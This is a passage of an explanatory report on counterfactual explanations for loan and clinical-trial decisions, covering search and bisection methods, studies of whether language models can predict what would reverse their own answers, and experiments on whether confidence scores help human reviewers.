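Le and colleagues use a similar procedure for their graphs of model confidence, moving one feature from its minimum to its maximum in fixed steps. If the steps are too coarse, the program can repeatedly halve the gap to narrow down the reversal point. Suppose it tries incomes £5,000 apart and finds that the lender refuses the clerk at £30,000 and approves her at £35,000. Halving that gap ten times locates the reversal at £34,000 to within £5.

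Before the program removes entries that nobody can verify, the results for the clerk might look like this:

| Entry | In the file | Decision reverses at | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | Card company |
| Yearly income | £30,000 | £34,000 | Employer |
| Time in job | 4 years | 8 years | Employer |
| Loan requested | £12,000 | £10,000 | No one, as it is her choice |

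The last row could prompt an offer of a smaller loan, but it gives the reviewer nothing to check. The other three rows are the complete list of single changes that reverse the decision, and the lender can rank them by how useful each check would be. This search needs no distance measure. With 12 entries and 20 values to try for each, it takes 240 runs of the model.

The program should check a feature's whole range because the model's decision may reverse more than once. Barocas and colleagues describe a credit model that favours people with two to four years in their job but not those with five or more. A program that stopped at the first reversal would report "two years" and miss the upper limit. A range is more informative. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) study explanations that give a lower and upper bound for each feature. With this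 kind of explanation, the clerk would see "£34,000 or more".

A reversing change in an unexpected direction can also reveal a faulty rule. Russell imagines an explanation in which an applicant would have been rated good if the last missed payment had been 7 months ago rather than 15. This would violate FICO's requirement that a more recent missed payment never improve the result. Russell's own model did not have this fault.

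When no single change reverses the decision, the program should report this and list the entries and ranges it tried, because it could have missed a reversal in a narrow range between two tested values or one outside the tested range. For the applicant with a score of 0.35 and two missed payments, it could report "No single correction would reverse this refusal. Removing both missed payments would." Testing every pair of 12 entries at 20 values each takes 26,400 runs, which is feasible for a fast model. Larger combinations quickly become impractical to test and would be hard for reviewers to check, so it makes sense to limit the search to groups of entries that could share a cause, such as those from the same credit bureau.

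If somebody has already confirmed every entry that could reverse the decision, as with the bus driver's start date, the program should report that too.

### Editing text until the decision changes

A letter or medical note has no fixed list of entries to vary. A program could delete or replace individual words, but many of the results would be ungrammatical. Newer methods ask a language model to write the edit. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, describe a method called iFlip, which works in a loop:

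1. A language model receives the text, the classifier's current answer and a different target answer. It edits the text to produce the target.
2. The classifier processes the edited text. If it gives the target answer, the program stops.
3. Otherwise, the language model receives feedback and tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that contributed most to its answer, or the language model's written comments on its own edit. The classifier is a separate model, so this differs from asking a language model what would reverse its own answer.

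Wang and colleagues compared iFlip with three earlier methods on film reviews, news articles and pairs of sentences. For the pairs, the classifier judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. On average, iFlip raised the share of edits that changed the classifier's answer by a relative 78.8%, but the edited texts became 4.95% less similar to the originals. The table compares iFlip with FIZLE, an earlier method that makes only one attempt. Both used the language model LLaMA 3.3, and iFlip used written feedback.

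| Text edited | FIZLE | iFlip |
|---|---|---|
| Film review | 92.4% | 99.6% |
| News article | 41.6% | 90.0% |
| First sentence of a pair | 40.2% | 56.6% |
| Second sentence of a pair | 53.4% | 68.0% |

The gain for news articles came with much heavier editing. Similarity to the original, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, fell from 0.71 to 0.53. An edit that turns a business story into a sports story may have to replace most of the text, and a reviewer could not then trace the new answer to any particular fact.

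The content of the feedback seems to matter less than the repeated attempts. In a test with a smaller language model, Wang and colleagues replaced the list of important words with random ones. The success rate for news articles was 79.4% with random words, 73.5% with written feedback and 74.2% with no feedback. Stopping at the first success mattered more, because further rounds sometimes undid edits that had worked.

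In a small user study, three people rated edits of ten news articles and preferred iFlip's edits to those of two earlier methods. Nobody tested whether the edits helped people make decisions. A lender using iFlip on applicants' letters would probably need to limit each edit to one factual claim, such as the date of a hospital stay, so that the reviewer had something definite to check.

### Changes that could not happen

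Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that searches for reversing changes use the same techniques as adversarial attacks, which alter an image so slightly that people barely notice but a classifier gives a completely different answer. They suggest that adversarial images work because they lie just outside the range of real images, and conclude that an altered input has to be possible as well as close to the original. They do not think the method is reliable for images yet.

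Loan files have far fewer inputs than images, but a complicated model can still give odd results. It might refuse the clerk at £30,000, approve her at £30,010 and refuse her again at £30,100. A search for the nearest change would return the £10 rise. A scan of the whole range in fine enough steps would show that the approval is an isolated quirk, in which case the reviewer should distrust the score rather than ask for payslips.

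Other changes are impossible because facts depend on one another. In census data, Mothilal and colleagues found that over a third of the changes involving education were infeasible, mostly because they gave a person a higher degree without raising their age. As with income and time in a job, this matters less to a reviewer than to an applicant, since a file can easily contain the right age and the wrong degree. Reviewers need to exclude implausible errors rather than implausible life changes.

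### Different answers from different choices

Several changes may be equally small. If incomes had a spread of £4,000, the clerk's extra income and her missed payment would each count as 1, and which one came first would depend on an arbitrary detail of the code. The obvious remedy is to show both. Barocas and colleagues warn that a company that gives applicants many explanations may reveal its model, but a lender has much less reason to hide its model from its own reviewers.

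Different models can also give different changes for the same person. Russell repeated the search for five of Wachter's law students using a different classifier. For one student with an exam score of 28.5, both classifiers required a change of race and a higher score, but one required a score of 35.8 and the other 38.8. This comparison did not test two equally accurate models, but such models could also disagree, for instance if income and time in a job tend to rise together and one model relies on income while the other relies on time in the job.

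A reviewer needs an explanation of the model that made the decision. Barocas and colleagues note that lenders routinely retrain their credit models, so the program has to keep that version. The lender could also run the clerk's file through a few retrained versions. If some of them approve her with the file unchanged, the refusal depended partly on chance in the training, and the reviewer has good reason to give it little weight.

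The most troubling objection is that whoever designs the search can steer its results. Barocas and colleagues argue that choosing which facts to disclose gives companies power that they could use for their own benefit. For example, a lender might explain how to qualify for the loan that earns it the most profit. They offer no experiment to test this, but Russell's work shows how a choice of distance could hide discrimination. Only 6% of the law students identified as black, so Wachter's distance treated a change of race as a very large change. Russell notes that the search might never have revealed the model's racial bias if that bias had been slightly weaker.

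A list limited to facts that reviewers can verify could hide discrimination in the same way, because it would leave out characteristics such as race that reviewers don't check. The program should therefore test legally protected characteristics too, and report any that reverse the decision to compliance staff. Changing one fact at a time makes manipulation harder because there is no distance measure to adjust. The designer still chooses which facts to list and the range for each, so the lender should settle these before any cases arrive and let an auditor rerun the search.

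## Can a language model say what would reverse its own answer?

Suppose the lender replaces its points-based model with a language model, which reads the clerk's form and covering letter and answers "approve" or "refuse". It refuses. The reviewer can get a counterfactual explanation without a search program by asking the model what would have made it approve. It might answer that it would have approved if the clerk had earned £38,000.

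A language model's answer to the reviewer's question is a self-generated counterfactual. The model generates it like any other text, without running itself on a file with an income of £38,000, so the answer is a prediction of the model's own behaviour and can be wrong. A search program runs the model on the altered file and reports a change only after the decision has reversed.

Both kinds of error can mislead a reviewer. If the decision actually reverses at £45,000, the change is not valid. A reviewer who finds that the clerk earns £39,000 may then approve the loan, wrongly believing the system would have approved it too. If the decision reverses at £31,000, the change is valid but much larger than necessary. A reviewer who finds that she earns £33,000 may let the refusal stand, even though the system would have approved the corrected file.

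### Changes that are too large or too small

To measure both errors, a researcher must know the smallest change that would really have reversed the decision. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, used tasks small enough to ask a model about every possible input. In one task, the model predicts from a person's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. The 80 ages and 24 levels of education make 1,920 possible people. A second task has 1,600 possible houses, and the model predicts whether each costs more than $1.5 million. A third has 1,936 possible patients who may have heart disease.

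The answers form a complete map of the model's decisions. The researchers then asked each model to change each input so that the model's answer would reverse, and looked up the changed input on the map. Each answer on the map came from a separate conversation, so the model's earlier answer could not influence it. The test compares the model's prediction of its own behaviour with what it does, so whether the model is right about real incomes or house prices doesn't matter.

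Mayne and colleagues measured distance by dividing each change by the full range of that feature and averaging over the features. For example, a model might predict that a 30-year-old with a high school diploma earns less than $50,000, and the smallest change that reverses the prediction might be to make him 34. Ages span 79 years, so this distance is ½ × 4/79, or 0.025. If the model instead proposes a 45-year-old with a bachelor's degree, which is five levels higher on an education scale that spans 23, the distance is ½ × (15/79 + 5/23), or 0.204. The excess distance is the difference between the two, about 0.18.

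The researchers tested seven models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.3 and two versions of DeepSeek-R1. In one kind of request, they asked for any change that would reverse the model's answer. In the other, they asked for the smallest such change and explained how to measure distance. The table gives averages over the seven models, with the overshoot calculated from valid changes only.

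| Task | Any change: valid | Overshoot | Smallest change: valid | Overshoot | Exactly the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 | 18% |
| House price | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 | 12% |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 | 14% |

When the models could make any change, they nearly always reversed their answer, but their changes were larger than necessary. All of o3's changes reversed its answer, with overshoots of 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. In 46% of the cases where o3 had to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, it set every feature to its maximum, which tells a reviewer nothing about which feature mattered.

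When asked for the smallest change that would reverse their answer, the models usually proposed one that was too small. Across all three tasks, they found the exact smallest change in 14.9% of cases. No model did well on every task. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest share of valid changes on income, at 67%, but only 18% on house prices. The pattern persisted when the researchers tried other distance measures, 20 rewordings of each request and a setting that makes the models' answers more random.

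These averages cover every possible input, and most inputs are not borderline. Mayne and colleagues note that a small change sometimes works because the original case was already close to the boundary. Requests for the smallest change may therefore succeed more often than these averages on cases in a review queue, though Mayne and colleagues did not report results for borderline cases separately. When these requests produced a valid change, it was the smallest possible at least half the time.

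### Why the models get it wrong

Mayne and colleagues tested three possible causes. The first was that a model might have no stable boundary to predict, because its answers change with the wording of the question. They asked Llama 3.3 the income question in 50 wordings. Its answers varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of its invalid changes stayed invalid under all 50 wordings.

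Poor arithmetic may also have been a cause. In a multiple-choice test, the models had to pick which of four houses was closest to a given one. Those that write out long reasoning before answering were right at least 98% of the time, while the others scored between 58% and 72%. Arithmetic may hold back the weaker models, but o3 scored 100% and still failed to find the smallest change in most cases.

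The third cause looks more likely. The researchers read 30 of the reasoning texts that the larger DeepSeek model wrote while working on house prices. The model reasoned sensibly about what makes houses expensive, but it never considered what it would answer about the altered house. The researchers then told it to propose a change, imagine seeing the altered house in a new conversation, predict its own answer, adjust the change and repeat this for at least five candidates. The share of valid changes rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the overshoot grew slightly. Many of the model's predictions seemed to be wrong.

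Mayne and colleagues suggest that models are bad at this because ordinary training never rewards them for predicting their own behaviour in a separate conversation. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it.

### Do larger models do better?

Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its success at this task. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found a strong link between success and model size. The study tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, from 1 billion to just over 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model classified film reviews and pairs of sentences, edited each text as little as possible to reverse its own answer, and then classified the edited version.

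The correlation between model size and the share of valid edits was 0.87, and the share rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Larger models were also more likely to edit the words that human annotators had marked as evidence for the answer.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, mainly because they measure small changes differently. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived the edit, and they explicitly do not claim to have found the smallest possible edits. If a model replaces "dreadful" with "wonderful" in a 300-word review, the text hardly changes, but the opinion moves from one extreme to the other. Perhaps "uneven" would have been enough. This edit could count as small in their study but as a large overshoot on a map like Mayne and colleagues'.

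The studies also cover different ranges of model size. The smallest model Mayne and colleagues tested has 27 billion parameters, and nearly all of its unrestricted changes were already valid. The other study starts at 1 billion, so the weakness of very small models may account for much of its trend.

The evidence is therefore consistent with larger models being better at finding which part of a text matters, but no better at judging how far a number has to move. A lender could expect more useful answers about the clerk's letter than about her income. The studies' results may still conflict on whether size helps. When asked for the smallest change, Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, beat Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, on all three of Mayne and colleagues' tasks. But these models come from different companies, and differences in training could hide an effect of size. Testing several sizes of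 one model family on the same three tasks could settle this.

All seven models in the 2025 study came out before May of that year, so newer ones may do better. The closest evidence on 2026 models comes from *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which asked models whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. In one test, a model answered a multiple-choice question that included a hint, such as a professor's opinion. The researchers then asked it whether it would have answered differently without the hint. Qwen3.5-397B identified only 19% of the cases in which removing the hint changed its answer. In a second test, where the hint was the user's own opinion about a personal dispute, it identified none. It almost always predicted that its answer would stay the same.

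Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which was shown the same conversations as an outside observer, recognised 62% and 32% of Qwen's changes. In a broader test, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted how edits would affect the older Gemma 3. When comparing an edit that affected Gemma with one that didn't, they gave the first a higher probability about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Recent models can therefore predict much about how other models behave. In these tests, however, they did not have to find the smallest change that would reverse their own answers.

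### When the stated reasons don't decide the case

A reviewer is more likely to see reasons for a refusal than the smallest change that would reverse it. If the reasons really explain the refusal, removing them should reverse it. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tests this on clinical trial matching, in which a system reads a patient's record and decides whether the patient may join a trial.

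The researchers took patients whom a language model had rejected and had another language model rewrite each record so that the stated reasons no longer applied. A further model discarded rewrites that introduced new problems. The original system then decided again using the rewritten record. The best system, which used GPT-4.1 and reasoned step by step before answering, reversed its decision in 65.0% of the remaining cases. The same method with the newer GPT-5 reversed 59.5%, and the worst system reversed 26.6%.

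Asking directly for the changes that would make the patient eligible helped only a little. One system reversed 48.9% of its decisions when the researchers removed the reasons it had given for them, and 57.7% when they made the changes it had listed.

Faulty rewriting may explain some of these failures. A clinician who checked a sample judged only about 80% of the rewrites to be valid. If that share holds for the best system, the system reversed its decision in between 56% and 81% of the properly rewritten cases, depending on how many of the faulty rewrites also led to a reversal. Even at 81%, the listed reasons were not enough in almost one case in five.

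A reason can also be true but incomplete. If a patient is too old for a trial and has poor kidney function, a system that mentions only the kidneys gives a true reason for rejection. But the rejection will stand even if a reviewer corrects the kidney result.

### Taking the decision away from the language model

The same researchers propose a system called VERDICT, in which a language model reads the documents but does not make the decision. The model translates the trial's requirements into logical conditions and fills in the patient's values. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true together, then decides whether the patient is eligible.

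Suppose a trial accepts people aged 18 to 65 whose kidney function is at least 60 and who have never had chemotherapy. A patient is 58, has a kidney function of 52 and has a record that does not mention chemotherapy. The hospital's policy is to treat silence as "no". VERDICT would proceed as follows:

1. The language model writes down the three conditions and the patient's values. It marks the age and kidney function as observed, and the absence of chemotherapy as an assumption that comes from the policy.
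2. The solver finds that the values break the kidney condition, so the patient is ineligible.
3. A second kind of solver holds the trial's conditions fixed and looks for the fewest patient values that would have to change. It finds one, the kidney function.
4. The language model puts the result into words. It gives the trial's own limit, "at least 60", and not whichever passing value the solver happened to try.

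The solver uses the same conditions to make the decision and to explain it, so the reversing change is always valid for those conditions. With GPT-4.1, VERDICT agreed with the reference answers in 90.2% of cases, compared with 87.9% for the best system that left the decision to a language model.

The guarantee does not cover the translation. If the language model miscopies the kidney function as 25, the solver will correctly explain a decision based on the wrong value. On one set of 363 cases, VERDICT's answers differed from the reference answers 59 times. The researchers traced 10 of these to misread requirements and 31 to assumptions about missing information. The assumptions at least appear in the output, so a reviewer can ask the patient about chemotherapy.

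VERDICT treats every change as equally large, which causes ties. For example, if the patient's kidney function were 70, he would be eligible, and failing any one of the three conditions would make him ineligible. A reviewer would do best to start with the chemotherapy, because nobody has confirmed it. The solver accepts weights, so a hospital could give a lower weight to changes in the entries that are most often wrong, much as a lender could with the distance −ln(q).

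This approach suits decisions that follow written rules. A lender could use it for a policy on excused payments, but not to estimate the probability of repayment. For decisions based on that probability, the old points-based model gives, without a language model, the exact changes that would reverse the outcome.

### Running the model again

When the language model does make the decision, the simplest safeguard is to test the change it proposes. The lender makes that change in a copy of the file, sends the copy to the same model with the same instructions, and checks whether the decision reverses. This has to happen in a new conversation, because the earlier refusal and the model's claim about what would reverse it may otherwise influence the second decision.

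The test has to use the model that made the decision. The anti-money-laundering system described earlier checks a language model's proposals against separate rules or a small scoring model. That filters out some poor suggestions but does not show what the language model itself would do.

Borderline cases need more than one run because a language model can give different answers to the same file. Suppose it approves the clerk's unchanged application in four runs out of ten. If the lender made an irrelevant change, such as correcting a spelling mistake, and ran the model once, the decision would appear to reverse 40% of the time. If the lender instead ran the altered file ten times and required at least eight approvals, this would happen about 1% of the time. If a model always gives the same answer to identical text, the lender can slightly vary the wording of the instructions between runs.

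The share of approvals can also serve as a rough score for the original file. The clerk's case is borderline because the model approved the original four times out of ten. If it had never approved the original in ten tries, a single approval of an altered file would be much stronger evidence that the alteration changed the answer.

### Shrinking a change that works

Mayne and colleagues' results suggest a way to get a change that is both valid and small. Models are good at proposing large changes that work, and a program can make those changes smaller. Suppose the language model claims that it would have approved the clerk at £60,000, and new runs confirm it. The reversal then lies somewhere between her recorded £30,000 and £60,000. The program can narrow this down by bisection, the repeated halving described in the previous section:

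| Income tested | Decision | Reversal lies between |
|---|---|---|
| £45,000 | Approve | £30,000 and £45,000 |
| £37,500 | Approve | £30,000 and £37,500 |
| £33,750 | Refuse | £33,750 and £37,500 |
| £35,625 | Refuse | £35,625 and £37,500 |
| £36,563 | Approve | £35,625 and £36,563 |

Five tests reduce a gap of £30,000 to less than £1,000. Narrowing it further has little point, because the model's answers become unstable very close to the boundary. The six-step plan that Mayne and colleagues gave to DeepSeek follows nearly the same logic, but the model had to imagine the result of each test. In the tests described here, every result comes from a real run, so the model's errors in predicting its own answers no longer matter.

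If the proposal alters several entries, the program first restores them one at a time and keeps each restoration that leaves the approval in place. Suppose the model proposes an income of £60,000 and no missed payment, and either change would be enough alone. The program will keep only the change it tries to undo second, so it should also test each altered entry separately.

Bisection can miss a nearer reversal that a scan of the whole range would find. But with 12 entries, 20 values for each and ten runs per value, a scan takes 2,400 runs of the language model. Asking the model for three suggestions, testing them and shrinking one takes about 80 runs. A letter has no fixed list of entries to scan, so asking the model may be the only practical way to start.

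### Training models to predict themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also tried to improve the predictions directly, using training data from experiments on the models' own behaviour. In one experiment, Gemma 3 explained a piece of code that generates random numbers. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 runs when the code used the names "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". Each such experiment shows whether a certain edit changes the model's behaviour, which gives the researchers a question with a known answer.

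They trained one model on about 37,000 such questions and another on about 40,000, then gave both the tests with hints, which were not part of the training. Half the cases in each test are real changes, so a model that always gives the same answer is right 50% of the time.

| Model and hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8, from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
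| Qwen3-8B, exam hint | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hint | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Training clearly helps, but in three of the four tests an untrained outside model did better. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model on data about themselves and about each other. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did after the same training. This suggests that the models learned general patterns in their behaviour, as an observer could, and had no special access to their own inner workings.

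In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for the opposite view. They trained Qwen3-8B to state how its answer would change if a hint were removed, using examples that described its behaviour before the training. The training shifted the model's behaviour slightly, so the examples gradually went out of date, but the model's explanations matched its new behaviour better than its old. On multiple-choice questions, they were right about its current answers 88% of the time. When the training did not also keep the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones, its explanations fitted the old model better. Organisations that update their models often might therefore not need new examples each time. However, Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single kind of task.

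These models predicted the effects of edits that someone else had chosen. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained models to propose their own one-word edits to a sentence. To make the training examples, they deleted each word in turn, found the one whose removal most reduced the model's confidence in its answer, and replaced it with a word that pointed to a different answer. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the share of valid edits rose from 30.3% to 59.5% on the sentiment of short posts and from 4.9% to 41.7% on news topics, but fell from 24.3% to 19.2% on pairs of sentences.

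A large share of the proposals still failed after training. Karvonen and colleagues point out that predicting the effect of an edit is not useful in itself when one can make the edit and run the model. Better predictions would save some runs, and they could matter more for systems that take hours over each case. But when a model processes a loan application in seconds, the lender has no good reason to skip testing the edit.

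### A procedure for asking, testing and shrinking

The lender can combine these methods as follows:

1. Run the original file ten times in separate conversations and record how often the model approves it. The clerk gets four approvals, so the lender treats the case as a borderline refusal.
2. Continue one of the conversations that ended in a refusal and ask for changes, using the prompt below.
3. Write each proposed change into its own copy of the file. Check that it does not contradict anything else there, since even careful rewriting often goes wrong.
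4. Run each copy ten times in new conversations. Keep the change if the model approves at least eight times.
5. If a change fails, tell the model so and let it try once more.
6. If a change to a number or date works, shrink it by bisection, with ten runs at each step.
7. Show the reviewer the original entry, the point at which the decision reverses, the number of approvals before and after, and who could confirm the fact.

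The prompt could read:

> You refused this application. Name up to three facts in it that would each have led you to approve if that fact alone had been different. Choose only facts that a document or another organisation could confirm. For each fact, copy the original words and write a replacement. Make the replacement different enough that you would clearly approve, because we will test smaller changes afterwards. If you find fewer than three, list fewer. Do not give reasons.

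The prompt asks for clear changes because models that aim for the smallest change often propose one too small to reverse their answer. It limits each proposal to a single fact because models otherwise tend to change everything. The models in Mayne and colleagues' study could alter every feature, so their 97% success rate on income probably won't carry over to a prompt that allows only one change.

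Two other choices are based on results from Kalyvas and colleagues. In 12 of 20 comparisons, their models produced the most valid edits when the request came in the same conversation as the original answer. The prompt doesn't ask for reasons because fewer edits were valid when the models first had to identify the key evidence, although those edits were smaller and looked more sensible to humans.

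If no proposal passes the tests, the lender should tell the reviewer that a reversing change may still exist. The model may have missed it, just as Qwen3.5-397B missed most of the hints that had changed its answers.

Suppose one proposal concerns the clerk's letter, which mentions that her contract ends in June. With "permanent" in place of the end date, the model approves nine times out of ten. The reviewer can then ask the clerk's employer a specific question about her contract.

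Even a change that passes every test shows only what the model's answer depends on, not whether the answer is right. Suppose another proposed change is to delete a sentence in which the applicant's manager doubts she can afford the loan. If the model approves nine times out of ten without that sentence, the change is just as valid. But the manager may know nothing about her finances, and the multiple-choice tests show that a stated opinion can easily sway a model. The reviewer should then give the refusal little weight and judge the application on the other evidence.

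## Do confidence scores make reviewers more accurate?

A confidence score takes a lender almost no extra work, because the model already computes it. Finding and testing changes that would reverse a decision takes more work, which is worthwhile only if reviewers decide better with those changes than with a score alone. In three experiments on predicting people's incomes, participants responded to confidence scores. One research team reports a gain in accuracy, but none of the experiments gives good evidence that adding a score to the model's answer improved final decisions.

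### Scores affect trust more than accuracy

Zhang and colleagues recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Participants predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status, and how often people with each of those traits earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases with feedback, each participant judged 40 more. In each case, they gave their own answer, saw information from a model, and then chose either their answer or the model's as final. They earned 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

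Half the participants saw the model's confidence score. The researchers also varied whether participants saw the model's answer and whether the model's inputs included the person's marital status, so there were eight versions with nine participants each. They drew equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%. Eight of the 40 cases therefore had a confidence between 50% and 60%, the range a lender might send to a reviewer.

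Without scores, participants chose the model's answer at about the same rate whatever its confidence. Participants who saw the scores chose it more often when confidence was above 80%, and seemed to choose it slightly less often when confidence was below 60%. People should use scores this way, but the researchers found no significant difference in final accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues think the scores didn't improve accuracy because people and the model struggled with the same cases. On their own, people were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. When the model was confident, people usually agreed with it already, so the score could change few decisions. When the model was unsure, people were slightly less accurate than it was, so they gained nothing by keeping their own answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that knowing when to trust the model may improve decisions only when the person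 has relevant information that the model lacks.

The researchers tried to create this situation by hiding marital status from the model and telling participants that they had an extra fact. This made no significant difference, but the test was weak. The model was right 83% of the time without marital status and 84% with it, so the extra fact added very little. A reviewer who phones the clerk's card company may learn something far more useful. The experiment was also small. With 36 people who saw scores and 36 who didn't, it could easily have missed a gain of a few percentage points.

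Zhang and colleagues show why the more encouraging results of some earlier experiments can mislead. In a study by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, the model was right 87% of the time and people 51%. Participants who received more information from the model became more accurate, but they also accepted more of its answers, right or wrong. When the model is so much more accurate than they are, accepting more of its answers is enough to raise their accuracy.

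### An experiment that reports a gain

Papantonis and Belle (2025), in *Why not both?*, used a similar task with 112 participants (their abstract gives 120) and raised the income threshold to $100,000 to allow for inflation. Each participant judged 16 cases, first alone and then with the model's help. One group saw only the model's answer, and a second also saw its confidence score. A third also saw how accurately the model classifies high and low earners in general, and a fourth saw all of this plus feature attributions.

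The researchers chose the cases so that people would feel sure about half of them and unsure about the rest. Within each half, the model's confidence was above 80% in some cases and below 65% in an equal number. The model was right in 75% of the cases overall.

Papantonis and Belle conclude that confidence scores were enough to raise accuracy, because participants who saw them were significantly more accurate than the model alone, while those who saw only its answers were not. The study's preprint, *Why not both?* (2023), gives each group's figures. The gains below are calculated from unrounded figures.

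| What participants saw | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with help | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 70.5% | 77.9% | 7.4 |
| Answer and score | 74.1% | 78.5% | 4.5 |
| Also general record | 77.6% | 79.9% | 2.2 |
| Also feature attributions | 76.7% | 78.3% | 1.6 |

The group with scores finished only 0.6 points ahead of the answer-only group. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy starts at exactly 75%, the model's own accuracy, while the interval for the answer-only group starts at 74.7%. The claim that scores made the difference depends on this 0.3-point gap. The answer-only group improved more, although it started lower and had more room to improve.

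The two experiments conflict much less than their conclusions suggest. In both, adding a score to the model's answer made little difference to accuracy. They differ on whether people working with the model can be more accurate than the model alone, probably because they chose cases differently. Papantonis and Belle's participants were nearly as accurate as the model from the start, and the researchers had deliberately included cases that were hard for either people or the model but easy for the other. Zhang and colleagues selected cases only by the model's confidence, and their participants were 10 points less accurate than the model.

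The preprint also breaks the gains down by how sure each side was. The table shows these gains in percentage points for the groups without and with the score.

| Participant | Model | Answer only | Answer and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Confident | 22.3 | 10.7 |
| Unsure | Unsure | 5.4 | 8.9 |
| Confident | Confident | 4.5 | −2.7 |
| Confident | Unsure | −2.7 | 0.9 |

The model's help was most useful when the participant was unsure and the model was confident. In those cases, participants who could not see the model's confidence score gained about twice as much as those who could. Unsure people tend to accept advice, and a confident model tends to give good advice, so unsure people can benefit without seeing the score.

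### What the extra information added

The group that saw feature attributions did much better on a final test of how the model works. On two questions about which changes to a person's profile would alter the model's prediction, this group averaged 0.9 more correct answers than the answer-only group, while people who saw scores without attributions did no better than the answer-only group. On a question about which fact had mattered most for one person, 64% of the attribution group and nobody in the other groups answered correctly.

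This understanding did not help them recognise when the model was wrong, in the test or in the main task. Selection may also explain part of their advantage, since only this group had to pass a quiz on reading the explanations before taking part.

When both the participant and the model were confident, the attribution group became 5.4 points less accurate after seeing the model's help. Papantonis and Belle suspect overreliance or too much information. However, the group that saw everything except the attributions also lost 5.4 points, so the attributions may not be the cause.

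Zhang and colleagues also tested feature attributions on nine additional people who did not see confidence scores. These participants followed the model's predictions equally often at every confidence level, and their accuracy was, if anything, lower. Attributions for low-confidence predictions often gave marital status as the main reason for predicting a high income. This reason is sensible, but it appears just as often when confidence is high, so it does not help people identify doubtful cases.

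Knowing the model's general record clearly affected whether people accepted its answers. Participants in Papantonis and Belle's study learned that the model recognised 91% of low earners but did much worse with high earners. When they were unsure and had disagreed with a confident model, they switched to its answer in 89% of cases if it predicted a low income and 41% if it predicted a high one. When participants saw only the confidence score, these figures were 60% and 57%.

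That reaction could easily be a mistake, because the record showed recall, which is the share of a class that the model recognises. A reviewer needs to know how often a given prediction is right. Suppose a model recognises 60 of 100 high earners and mistakes 10 of 300 low earners for high ones. Its recall for high earners is 60%, but when it predicts a high income, it is right 60 times out of 70, or 86%. A lender that wants to show reviewers a general record should use the second figure.

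### Why a score has less to offer near the threshold

Confidence scores improved accuracy most when the reviewer was unsure and the model was confident, which never happens in a queue of borderline cases. Reviewers also know before they see the score that the model is unsure, because only borderline cases are in the queue.

A calculation shows how little the exact score can add to a reviewer's accuracy. Suppose a model is well calibrated and its confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. A reviewer who is right 65% of the time at every level of confidence does best to take the model's answer only when its confidence is above 65%. She is then right in 77% of cases, compared with 75% if she always takes the model's answer and 65% if she never does.

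Now suppose she sees only cases with a confidence between 50% and 60%, and is right 58% of the time on these harder cases. The best she can do with the score is to take the model's answer when its confidence is above 58%. This raises her accuracy from 58% to 58.2%.

The preprint contains weak evidence that low scores could help in another way. When the model was unsure, people who saw its score gained 4.9 points from its help, compared with 1.3 for those who saw only its answer. Perhaps a low score stops people from abandoning a right answer because the model disagrees. But each group had only about 28 people, who each judged eight such cases, so the difference is about eight decisions out of 224 and could well be chance. The researchers did not test this difference, and their 65% cut-off for "unsure" also includes cases that a lender with a 60% cut-off would decide automatically.

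### Reviewers' confidence in themselves

To use a score well, reviewers must compare it with how likely they are to be right themselves. Suppose the model refuses the clerk's loan with 54% confidence, and the reviewer is 70% sure that the lender should approve it. If reviewers who feel 70% sure are right only half the time, the model's refusal is slightly more likely to be correct, even though the reviewer is more confident. The model's confidence is always low in borderline cases, so even moderately confident reviewers will tend to overrule it, whether or not their confidence is justified.

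Researchers often measure this problem with the expected calibration error. They group a person's answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, a reviewer might be 70% sure of 60 decisions and right on 33 of them (55%), and 90% sure of another 40 and right on 32 (80%). The gaps are 0.15 and 0.10, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13.

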